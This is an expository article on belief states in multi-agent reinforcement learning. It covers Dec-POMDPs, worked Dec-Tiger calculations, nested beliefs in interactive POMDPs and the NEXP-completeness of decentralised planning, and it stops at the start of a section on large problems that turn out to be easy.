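# Belief states in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why they scale poorly and what replaces them

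## What is hidden, and from whom

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a network router or a program that plays cards. In most problems of practical interest, no agent sees everything relevant to its choice. One remedy is a belief state, or belief, which is a probability distribution over whatever the agent cannot see. The agent revises it as it acts and observes. The theory for a single agent came out of operations research in the 1960s and is well understood. With several agents, a belief has to cover much more and the computation needed to find it exactly grows very fast, so much of the later research looks for alternatives that need less computation.

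### One agent with poor sensors

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The environment state is the full true situation at one time step, here the robot's actual position. At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving to the next intersection, and receives an observation, such as the look of the junction in front of it. Both actions and observations are unreliable. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A reward is a number that scores each action in each state. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions, and the horizon is the number of steps over which its rewards count. If the horizon is infinite, a discount factor below one shrinks later rewards so that the total stays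 finite.

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, where S, A and Ω are the sets of environment states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

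The simplest robot would act only on its latest observation. This is a reactive policy, and in the office building it means doing the same thing at every corner that looks the same. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use memory, though in some easier classes of problem they do just as well. To do better, the robot needs its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far, but that history gets longer at every step.

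In a POMDP, a belief compresses the history into a probability for each environment state, b(s) = Pr(s | history). The robot can update it at each step with Bayes' rule, without reprocessing the whole history. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. If it considered only the likeliest floor, it would ignore its uncertainty, when its best action may be to go and read a sign. The full belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history needed to act optimally. This holds only if the robot computes the belief properly, which requires the correct transition and observation models, T and O.

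### Several agents with one reward

For a team, the corresponding model is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by nine parts, written here as ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩:

- D is the set of n agents.
- S is the set of environment states.
- A is the set of joint actions, where a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ has one action from each agent.
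- T gives Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state after a joint action.
- Ω is the set of joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩.
- O gives Pr(o | a, s′), the probability of a joint observation.
- R(s, a) is one reward for the whole team.
- h is the horizon.
- b₀ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

This model is close to a POMDP, but the information is divided among the agents. Agent i receives only its own component oᵢ of the joint observation and knows only its own action aᵢ, so it must choose actions based on its own history. A solution is a joint policy, one policy per agent, each of which maps that agent's history to an action. The agents also don't see the reward while they act. Oliehoek and Amato withhold it because a reward can reveal the environment state, whereas reinforcement learning usually lets the learner see it. If the agents have separate rewards,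 the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) describes as having self-interested agents, each with its own utility function.

Agents are restricted to their own histories when they act, but they need not be while they learn. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the training procedure may use information from all agents, including the environment state and every agent's policy. Each trained agent then acts on its own history alone. Amato says that nobody has defined the idea formally, and takes it to include any information or coordination that is available to the agents during learning but not during execution.

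### Three things an agent may not know

Oliehoek and Amato use the example of two recycling robots that clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin alone, but a large bin takes both. A robot deciding whether to drive to a large bin faces three unknowns. It may not know the environment state, in this case whether the bin is full. It may not know what the other robot has observed, for instance whether that robot passed the bin an hour ago and found it overflowing. And it may not know how the other robot chooses its actions, for instance whether it would wait at a large bin it had seen was full or carry on with the small ones.

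A single agent faces only the first of these, because the only history and policy involved are its own, and it knows both. T accounts for other activity in the building, such as people filling the bins, with fixed probabilities. With a second robot, the next state depends on the robots' joint action, and each robot knows only its own part. To predict its partner's action, a robot must estimate what the partner has seen and how the partner responds to it.

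Oliehoek and Amato find two faults in treating the partner as part of the environment and its behaviour as noise. This shortcut lowers the value of the best policy the agent can reach, and it cannot represent a partner whose behaviour shifts as the partner's own information changes, as happens with any partner that has a memory.

An agent may not know the environment state, its partners' policies or their observations, and removing one of these unknowns can leave the others in place. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues study teams whose policies come from one central planner. Each agent knows exactly how its partners choose actions, but at run time it does not know what they have observed. Robots with a free and instant radio link do know each other's observations, but these do not always determine the environment state, because it may include something no robot has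 observed, such as the contents of a bin. If the state consists only of the robots' locations and each robot knows its own, their combined observations determine the state, although each robot alone knows only part of it.

A belief over environment states is enough for a single agent, but an agent in a team needs a multi-agent belief, which is a joint belief over the environment state and the other agents' histories or policies. Nair and colleagues fix the policies of all the other agents, which leaves the remaining agent with an ordinary POMDP whose state pairs the environment state with the others' observation histories. Oliehoek and Amato pair the environment state with the policies the others will follow from now on. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) treats the two versions as equivalent. This makes sense once the other agents'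 policies are fixed, because an agent's known policy and history determine what it will do after any further observation.

A multi-agent belief depends on the partners' policies, which are not among the nine parts of a Dec-POMDP. The designer is trying to find them. Oliehoek and Amato conclude that multi-agent beliefs are useful only inside the planning process, for "what-if" reasoning about policies the others might follow. That is right for a designer who starts from the model alone, but an agent that knows its partner's fixed policy already has this input.

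### The two-agent tiger problem

A small problem usually called Dec-Tiger illustrates these distinctions. Nair and colleagues adapted it from a single-agent puzzle in 2003, and it has been a standard test ever since. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely at the start. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15, independently of the other. They cannot tell each other what they heard.

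If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues. Each agent then hears a sound from the left or right at random, which carries no information. An agent that was listening cannot tell that its partner opened a door. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) concede in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that it would arguably be more natural to end the episode when a door opens, or to let the agents see what they found.

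The team's rewards, from the main version in Nair and colleagues, are these:

| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| One opens right, the other listens | +9 | −101 |

When both agents open the treasure door, they receive more than twice the reward that one agent gets by opening it alone. When both open the tiger's door, the penalty is about half what it is when one agent opens it alone. If they open different doors, they receive a large penalty wherever the tiger is.

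An agent that has listened once and heard the tiger on the left gives the left side a probability of 0.85. If its partner were certain to open the right door, the average reward for opening that door too would be 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. If the partner were going to listen instead, the average would be 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. In a third case, the partner has also listened once and follows the same rule as the agent, so it opens the door opposite the one where it heard the tiger. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225 and both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225. In the remaining 25.5 per cent of cases they hear different sides and open different doors. The average is then 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2. The agent's belief about the tiger is the same in all three cases, but the value of opening the door ranges from 9.5 to −12.2 depending on what the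 partner has heard and how it responds.

The partner's policy also affects how informative a sound is. A noise from the left is 85 per cent reliable if the partner was listening and uninformative if the partner was opening a door. The agent cannot see which action the partner took, so in this problem an agent that knows nothing about its partner's policy cannot even compute a correct belief about the tiger.

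For a horizon of three steps, the best policy is for each agent to listen twice, then open a door if the two sounds agreed and listen again if they did not. Oliehoek and Amato draw this policy as a tree. With the rewards above, it earns about 5.2 on average, whereas listening at every step would lose 6. The policy requires memory, because an agent that reacts only to the latest sound cannot tell whether it agrees with the previous one.

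Researchers still use the problem, sometimes with different numbers. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) keeps the reward table but lowers the hearing accuracy to 0.75 and lets the agents share their histories some of the time. Scores from that version can't be compared with those from the original.

### What a builder has to settle first

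Before choosing a method, a builder should write down what is hidden, and from which agent. If every agent's own observation identifies the environment state, each agent can act on what it sees without a belief about the state. If only the pooled observations identify it, the uncertainty arises because the information is divided among the agents, and letting them share observations may help more than giving one agent better sensors. In the tiger problem, even the pooled sounds leave some doubt about the state, so both sharing and better sensors would help.

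Computing exact beliefs requires a model that gives the probabilities in T and O as numbers. These are known in the tiger problem but usually not for a warehouse full of robots. A simulator provides less information because it generates sample outcomes but not their probabilities. It can still give the training procedure access to the environment state and every agent's history, which makes centralised training possible. Without a model or a simulator, according to Amato, the agents have to learn separately while they interact, with no coordination beforehand.

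Agents that one team trains and deploys together can, at least in principle, have access to each other's policies. An agent that will work with people, or with another company's robots, cannot rely on this. It has to infer its partners' policies from the actions it observes, or use a policy that depends little on theirs.

Finally, what is hidden depends on how well the agents can communicate. If they can share every observation immediately, without error or penalty, the Dec-POMDP becomes a multiagent POMDP. All agents then hold the same belief over environment states and can choose joint actions from it, as if one controller ran the team. In the tiger problem, they would no longer open different doors by accident. Real communication is seldom this good. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) note in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*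 that limited bandwidth typically prevents every agent from broadcasting all the necessary information to all the others, and that the channel may also be unreliable. Al-Husseini and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which an aircraft and a boat must move a patient together and can exchange histories only in certain positions. For such a team, the amount hidden changes from one step to the next and depends partly on where the agents choose to go.

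## Computing an exact belief, and what must be known first

### One agent listening alone

A single agent can compute its belief with one formula. Suppose it holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Its new probability for each environment state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the next state using the action but not the observation. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

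The original tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues has one agent in front of the two doors. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so only the sound changes the belief. The agent starts at 0.5 for each side. If it hears the tiger on the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for the left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the right. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.85 and 0.15. After a second "left", the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right, the products would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

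Every "left" multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, about 5.7, and every "right" divides them by the same number. Even after listening forty times, an agent needs to remember only which side it has heard more often and by how many. In this version, the reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. With one step remaining, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. For an agent that plays on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues find it best to listen until one side has been heard two more times than the other, then open the opposite door.

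The belief b is a sufficient statistic because of the Markov property. The agent can compute the expected reward of each action, the probability of each next observation and the belief that would follow that observation from b alone. Knowing the actions and observations that led to b would not change any of these numbers.

### A second listener

Now let two agents listen twice each, and suppose one of them has heard "left" both times. It still gives the left side 0.97. If the tiger is on the left, its partner has heard "left" twice with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, one sound from each side with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and "right" twice with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If the tiger is on the right, the probabilities of two "lefts" and two "rights" swap. Weighting the two cases by 0.97 and 0.03 gives the agent's joint belief:

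| What the partner heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" twice | 0.7007 | 0.0007 | 0.70 |
| One of each | 0.2473 | 0.0077 | 0.26 |
| "Right" twice | 0.0218 | 0.0218 | 0.04 |

Suppose the partner follows the three-step policy from the previous section, which opens a door after two matching sounds and otherwise listens again. With the team's rewards, opening the right door is worth 0.7007 × 20 − 0.0007 × 50 + 0.2473 × 9 − 0.0077 × 101 − 0.0436 × 100, or about 11.1. Listening is worth about 3.7, so the agent should open the door. If it assumed that its partner would open the same door, it would expect 17.9.

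Waiting for the second sound makes the agent more certain where the tiger is and makes the two agents less likely to open different doors. When both agents open a door after a single sound, they choose different doors 25.5 per cent of the time. For an agent that opens after two matching sounds, the risk is 4.4 per cent.

A belief about the tiger alone is no longer a sufficient statistic. An agent at the third step that has listened twice and heard one sound from each side gives each side probability 0.5. Listening again is worth 3.7, because a partner that opens a door will usually choose the right one. If the agent instead opened a door at the second step, the tiger moved to a random side, and the agent again gives each side 0.5. The partner doesn't know about the move. Its second sound was random, so it matches the first half the time, and the partner then opens a door with an even chance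 of finding the tiger. Listening is now worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 101) − 0.5 × 2 = −24. The two histories give the same belief about the tiger, but the value of listening differs by almost 28 points.

If the agents could pool everything they had heard, the difficulty would disappear. Al-Husseini and colleagues give the update for that case, the single-agent formula with joint actions and joint observations. Without pooling, the agent that heard "left" twice cannot tell whether the pooled belief would be 0.999 (if its partner heard the same), 0.97 (if the partner heard one of each) or 0.5 (if the partner heard "right" twice).

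### The multi-agent update

What the agent can compute is a multi-agent belief, here over pairs of an environment state and a partner history. Call the agent i and its partner j. At each step the partner's history hⱼ grows by one action and one observation, and becomes hⱼ′ = (hⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ). When the agent has taken action aᵢ and observed oᵢ, its new belief is

b′(s′, hⱼ′) = η × πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ) × Σₛ O(s′, a, o) T(s, a, s′) b(s, hⱼ)

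Here a = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is the joint action and o = ⟨oᵢ, oⱼ⟩ is the joint observation. πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ) is the probability that the partner's policy picks aⱼ after hⱼ, and η makes the updated probabilities sum to one. *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (He, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) gives a version of this update with a separate probability for each agent's observation.

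In the tiger problem, the partner is certain to listen at the first step, so πⱼ is 1. If the agent hears "left", the pair "tiger on the left, partner heard left" has an unnormalized probability of 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.36125. Dividing by the probability of hearing "left", which is 0.5, gives a belief of 0.7225. Repeating the calculation once produces the table above.

The update needs four inputs:

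- b₀, the initial distribution over environment states, with which the calculation starts.
- T, the transition model, for every joint action.
- O, the observation model, including how likely the agents' observations are to occur together.
- πⱼ, the partner's policy, for every history the partner might have.

A single agent needs only b₀, T and O.

In many games the agents can see each other's actions. The agent then keeps only the partner histories that contain the action it saw, and uses πⱼ to infer what the partner knows. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich et al., 2022) gives the formula for this case. Suppose the tiger agents could watch each other. One agent has heard a sound from each side, and sees its partner open the right door after listening twice. If the partner follows the three-step policy, it must have heard "left" twice, so the agent's probability that the tiger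 was on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.97. If the partner picks doors at random, the probability stays at 0.5.

### Getting the inputs, and getting them wrong

The initial distribution is usually the easiest to find. The rules of a card game fix it, and a warehouse may have records of where things tend to be. Errors in it tend to shrink as observations accumulate. If the tiger started on the left in only one episode in ten, the agent's belief that it is on the left would be 0.97 after two "lefts", when it should be 0.78, but 0.999 after four, when it should be 0.99. However, if the agent gives a state zero probability, no observation can bring it back unless T allows the environment to move into that state.

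Planners can also use b₀ to limit the beliefs they consider. According to Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, the algorithm of Nair and colleagues considers only beliefs that the agent can reach from b₀. A later extension handles teams that do not know their starting distribution by covering every possible one.

T and O are harder to obtain outside games. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) is about planning inspections and repairs for systems with several components. Here T describes how components deteriorate, and O describes how inspection results relate to the actual damage. An engineer could estimate T from maintenance records and O by inspecting parts whose condition is already known. If a simulator exists, the designer can run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs,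 but this works only when there are few enough states and actions to sample each one adequately.

If T understates how fast a component deteriorates, the agent keeps trusting an inspection long after it is out of date. An error in O makes the agent too sure or not sure enough. Suppose the agent in the single-agent tiger problem assumes its hearing is 85 per cent accurate when the true figure is 65. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, it puts the probability that the tiger is there at 0.97, but the evidence supports only 0.78. It opens the right door expecting to gain about 6.7 and loses 14.7 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with 65 per cent accuracy, the best rule is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard five more times on one side than on the other.

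With two agents, a builder has to record both sensors together, in the same place and at the same time, because separate tests can't show whether the sensors make errors at the same moments. In the tiger problem, the agents mishear independently. If an echo in the corridor misled both at once, each would still be right 85 per cent of the time, but they would always hear the same thing and never open different doors by accident. An agent that heard "left" twice could then expect the full reward of 17.9 on average.

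The partner's policy is the input most likely to be missing, and if the designer cannot supply it, the agent has to estimate it. One way is to include a set of candidate policies in the belief, so that each observation raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. This is the approach He and colleagues take in a simulated organisation with five levels of financial health, where each worker gets an unreliable signal of what the others did. Their agents combine the belief with reinforcement learning, and they learned the best policy faster than several alternatives even when the true policy was not among the candidates. The result is encouraging, but the problem is small. The learning may also have made up for errors in the belief, because a learner can discover which action works best at a given belief even if the probabilities in it are wrong. A planner that treats the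 probabilities as correct cannot make up for errors in this way.

In the tiger problem, a wrong assumption about the partner's policy can cause two errors. First, it can distort the belief about the tiger. Suppose the partner always listens at the first step but, one time in five, opens a door at the second step regardless of what it has heard. Hearing "left" twice then justifies a belief of 0.90 that the tiger is on the left, not 0.97, because the second sound may have been random. Second, it can distort the prediction of the partner's next action. Suppose the partner listens twice, as expected, but then opens the door opposite its latest sound instead of waiting for two matching sounds. The joint belief in the table is still correct, but opening the right-hand door is now worth −0.9, not 11.1.

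Larger games show the same dependence. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Muglich and colleagues tested thirteen policies trained by the same self-play method, in which copies of one policy control all the players, with only the random seed changed. The policies averaged 23.97 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, but 6.26 when paired with one another. Each had developed its own conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of action that work only with partners who learned the same ones. In one policy, a hint about green might also mean that the rightmost card is playable, while another might use yellow for this. The drop in score reflects all the effects of unfamiliar conventions, and wrong beliefs account for only part of it.

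If the partner's policy is unknown but its actions are visible, the agent can leave πⱼ out and keep only what follows from the rules. Muglich and colleagues call this a grounded belief. The agent still learns from a hint that a card is green, but it infers nothing from the partner's choice of that hint over another. This is safe with a stranger, but it discards a lot of information when the partner is familiar. The agent can't do this in the tiger problem, because it doesn't see its partner's actions.

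### Partners that are still learning

So far we have assumed that πⱼ is fixed. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) note that when the other agents are learning, the environment appears to the agent to be changing. To keep its belief exact, the agent would need the partner's current policy at every step. It could work out that policy only if it knew the partner's learning rule and everything the partner had learned from, including the effects of the agent's own behaviour.

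An agent that updates its belief using an outdated version of its partner's policy will misread the partner's actions. Suppose the agents in the tiger problem can see each other's actions, and the partner used to open a door after one sound but now waits for two that match. When the partner listens at the second step, the agent cannot explain this with the old policy. If the old policy gave listening a probability of zero at that step, the update fails, because every partner history gets probability zero and the belief cannot be normalised.

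Designers can avoid this during planning by improving one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, so that each step uses a correct πⱼ. Nair and colleagues do this for each agent in turn and stop when no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. The team can still end up with a poor joint policy, since some improvements require two agents to change at once.

Computing an exact belief is harder when agents adapt to each other during play. *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studies teams whose members don't know how much computing power the others have and try to infer it from their moves. Noise can make two agents' beliefs differ slightly at the start. Each agent then acts a little differently from what the other expects, and the next update drives their beliefs further apart. To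 counter this, the paper makes each update less drastic.

### Beliefs about beliefs

When an agent reasons about its partner, the partner may also be reasoning about the agent. The partner's actions then depend on what it believes about the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed the interactive POMDP for this case in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. It is meant for agents that may have different goals and have no central planner to give them policies.

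In an interactive POMDP, the agent's belief covers the environment state and a model of the partner. The model can be a simple rule, such as choosing every action equally often, or it can describe a rational agent with its own belief, rewards, transition model and observation model. To predict a rational partner's next action, the agent solves the partner's decision problem from the partner's point of view. The agent no longer needs to know πⱼ in advance, but it must know, or hold a belief about, the partner's belief, rewards and models. It must also assume that the partner chooses the best action given these.

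The beliefs come in levels. Suppose both tiger agents have listened once and the agent heard "left":

- At level 0, the agent's belief covers only the environment state. It gives the left side 0.85. Any effect the partner has on the environment goes into T as fixed noise, so this is an ordinary POMDP.
- At level 1, the belief also covers the partner's level-0 belief. The agent gives a probability of 0.745 to the partner being 85 per cent sure of the left, and 0.255 to it being 85 per cent sure of the right.
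- At level 2, the belief covers the partner's level-1 belief. The agent reasons that a partner that heard "left" gives 0.745 to the agent having heard "left" too, while a partner that heard "right" gives this only 0.255.

An agent's belief about another agent's belief has to be a full distribution, because an average can hide what the agent needs to predict the other's actions. Moreno and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the tiger game. One player listens at the doors, and half the time it hears a growl that reveals exactly where the tiger is. A second player, further away, can hear whether the tiger growled but not from which side. Averaged over many games, the first player's probability for the left is 0.5 whether or not there was a growl. But after a growl, the first player is certain of one side and will open a door, while after silence it doesn't know where the tiger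 is and will listen again. The second player can predict this only if it distinguishes between the first player being certain of a side, even if the second can't tell which, and being uncertain.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested a level-1 agent on a tiger game in which each agent has its own rewards and a listening agent also hears a creak, with 90 per cent accuracy, when the other opens a door. They compared it with a level-0 agent that expects its partner to listen 80 per cent of the time and to open each door 10 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the partner has one step left, that its belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that it opens a door only when it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. With one step to go, the two agents did equally well. With two, the level-1 agent did better because it took account of how many steps its partner had left.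 With three, it gained more by tracking its partner's belief. After one growl and no creak, it put the probability that its partner would listen again at 97 per cent.

When the level-1 agent hears a creak, it discards the growls it heard before, because the tiger has probably moved. It also infers that its partner has lost its information and will not open a door for the next two steps. Two matching growls are then enough for the agent to act on, even if they contradict its initial belief.

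The problem sets no highest level, since modeling a level-2 partner takes a level-3 agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that infinitely nested beliefs can only be approximated. An agent that was optimal with no limit on nesting would need a model of its partner that contained a model of the agent itself, and they compare this self-reference to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. The designer therefore chooses a highest level and builds up from level 0. If each level allows M models of the partner, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about a thousand with ten models and three levels.

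*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses random samples to represent the beliefs at each level of nesting. This makes the large space of beliefs more manageable but does not reduce the number of policies to consider.

Stopping at a fixed level assumes that the lowest-level agent does not reason about others, and that the partner always reasons at a lower level than the agent. When two level-1 agents meet, each treats the other as a level-0 agent, and both are wrong. How much this error matters depends on the game. Moreno and colleagues, who train neural networks to represent nested beliefs, report that higher levels improved their agents' results, but they expect strongly diminishing returns. I would not go beyond level 1 without evidence that the partners reason about the agent.

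A team that trains together can also avoid the nesting by computing a belief only from information that all the agents share. Jin and colleagues explain that this belief is the same for every agent, so none has to guess the others' version of it.

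## Estimating the cost before building

The joint belief in the previous section's table had six entries, few enough to work out by hand. Whether the method works on a larger problem depends on the number of environment states and the number of histories the partners could have had. If the designer also has to find the policies, the number of possible policies matters too. These numbers grow at very different rates, and the designer can estimate all of them before writing any code.

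### Counting states, histories and policies

Suppose ten robots move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each robot can be in any of 400 cells, so there are 400¹⁰ joint positions, or about 10²⁶. An exact belief needs a probability for each one, which at four bytes per number would fill about 400 trillion terabytes. A robot that knows its own position still has to cover the 400⁹ joint positions of the other nine, or about 2.6 × 10²³.

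If the robots' positions are independent given what the agent has seen, ten separate lists of 400 probabilities hold the same information in 4,000 numbers. But this independence is easily lost. If the agent learns that one robot has just left the charging station, but not which one, evidence that it was a particular robot is also evidence that it wasn't any of the others.

The number of states is exponential in the number of agents, but it stays the same as time passes. The number of histories does not. A partner that receives one of |Ω| possible observations at each step has |Ω|ᵗ possible observation histories after t steps, and a multi-agent belief pairs each of them with each state. In the tiger problem, this gives 2 × 2² = 8 pairs after two sounds and 2,048 after ten. With four partners instead of one, ten sounds give 2 × 2⁴⁰ pairs, or about 2.2 trillion. (If the partners also choose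 some actions at random, their actions multiply the count as well.)

Histories that the partner's policy treats the same way can share an entry, as "left, right" and "right, left" did in the previous section's table. If a partner keeps listening and its policy depends only on how often it has heard each side, its 1,024 histories after ten sounds reduce to 11 cases. Such merges are worth looking for early, since they can remove the exponential growth altogether.

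Policies grow fastest. A deterministic policy is a tree with one action at the first step, one for each observation at the second, one for each pair of observations at the third, and so on. Over a horizon of h steps, the number of actions to fill in is

1 + |Ω| + |Ω|² + … + |Ω|ʰ⁻¹ = (|Ω|ʰ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1)

Each can be any of |A| actions, so an agent has |A| to the power of this number of policies. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, the counts are:

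| Horizon | Actions to fill in | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies per second would take five seconds to check them all at horizon 3, six and a half years at horizon 4, and about 10¹⁶ years at horizon 5. The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

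### What the NEXP theorem covers

Good algorithms skip most of these policies, so the counts alone don't prove that the problem is hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least a given number K is NEXP-complete. The result holds for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states.

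NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description, even if finding one takes much longer. A NEXP-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, because a fast procedure can rewrite every other NEXP problem as a case of it.

To show that the Dec-POMDP question is this hard, Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling problem already known to be NEXP-complete. Each instance has a set of tile types, rules for which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and a required tile for the top left corner. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill an n by n grid without breaking the rules. Because n is written in binary, a short description can specify a huge grid.

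The Dec-POMDP they build from it works like the questioning of two suspects in separate rooms. The environment picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type for its position. The reward is 0 if the answers pass these checks and −1 if they fail:

- If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first position is the top left corner, its tile must be the required one.
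- If the positions are neighbours, the rules must allow the two tiles together.

Neither agent knows which position the other was shown, so each needs an answer for every cell. The first check forces both to use the same plan, and they can be sure of a reward of 0 only if that plan is a valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the questioning takes 40 steps, but each policy must contain more than a million answers. The Dec-POMDP stays small because its state records only whether the positions match or touch.

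A single controller that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that pass the check for that pair, and could choose differently the next time. Decentralisation makes the problem harder because a team member has to choose one action that serves all the situations its partner might be in, whereas a single agent can settle each branch of its policy tree separately.

For one agent, the corresponding question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. Researchers have proved that NEXP-complete problems have none, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time,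 though this rests on an unproved assumption.

The theorem shows that finding a good joint policy is NEXP-complete, which doesn't imply that computing a multi-agent belief is. Beliefs are used to check a proposed policy, rather than to find one, in the half of the proof that shows the problem is in NEXP. There, Bernstein and colleagues convert every possible sequence of joint observations into a belief over states and compute the policy's expected reward, all in exponential time.

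If the partners' policies are fixed, an agent updates its belief by applying the formula from the previous section to a list that may be very long, and the theorem is no reason to avoid approximating this update by sampling. But even a team that can calculate beliefs accurately with little compute still has to find its policies.

The problem remains difficult even when the agents' pooled observations identify the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this for three or more agents by adding an agent that sees the whole state but has only one action and cannot communicate. Its observations make the pooled observations identify the state, but the other agents' problem is unchanged. A later version of the proof covers two agents.

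### Infinite horizons and approximate answers

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a given value. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites a proof that this holds even for one agent with discounted rewards. It also holds for teams, because a single-agent problem can be treated as a team problem in which the other members' actions have no effect.

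If a small error is acceptable, a designer can avoid undecidability by solving a finite version of the problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the total discounted reward is at most 20, and everything after the first 104 steps adds less than 0.1. The designer can cut the problem off there, although a policy tree 104 steps deep is still far too large for exhaustive search.

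Accepting an approximate solution does not avoid the worst case either. The tiling proof does not establish this, because the difference in reward between a valid tiling and an invalid one can be tiny. The grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells has about 1.1 trillion pairs of positions. If no valid tiling exists, the best plan might fail on only one pair and lose about 10⁻¹² on average, which a planner with any realistic tolerance would miss. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that approximate solutions are also NEXP-hard to find. For a single agent, Golowich and colleagues report that approximating the best value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard, and that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard.

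### Large problems that turn out to be easy

All these results concern the hardest cases of a general problem. A builder's particular problem may be much easier, but its size is a poor guide to how hard it is.

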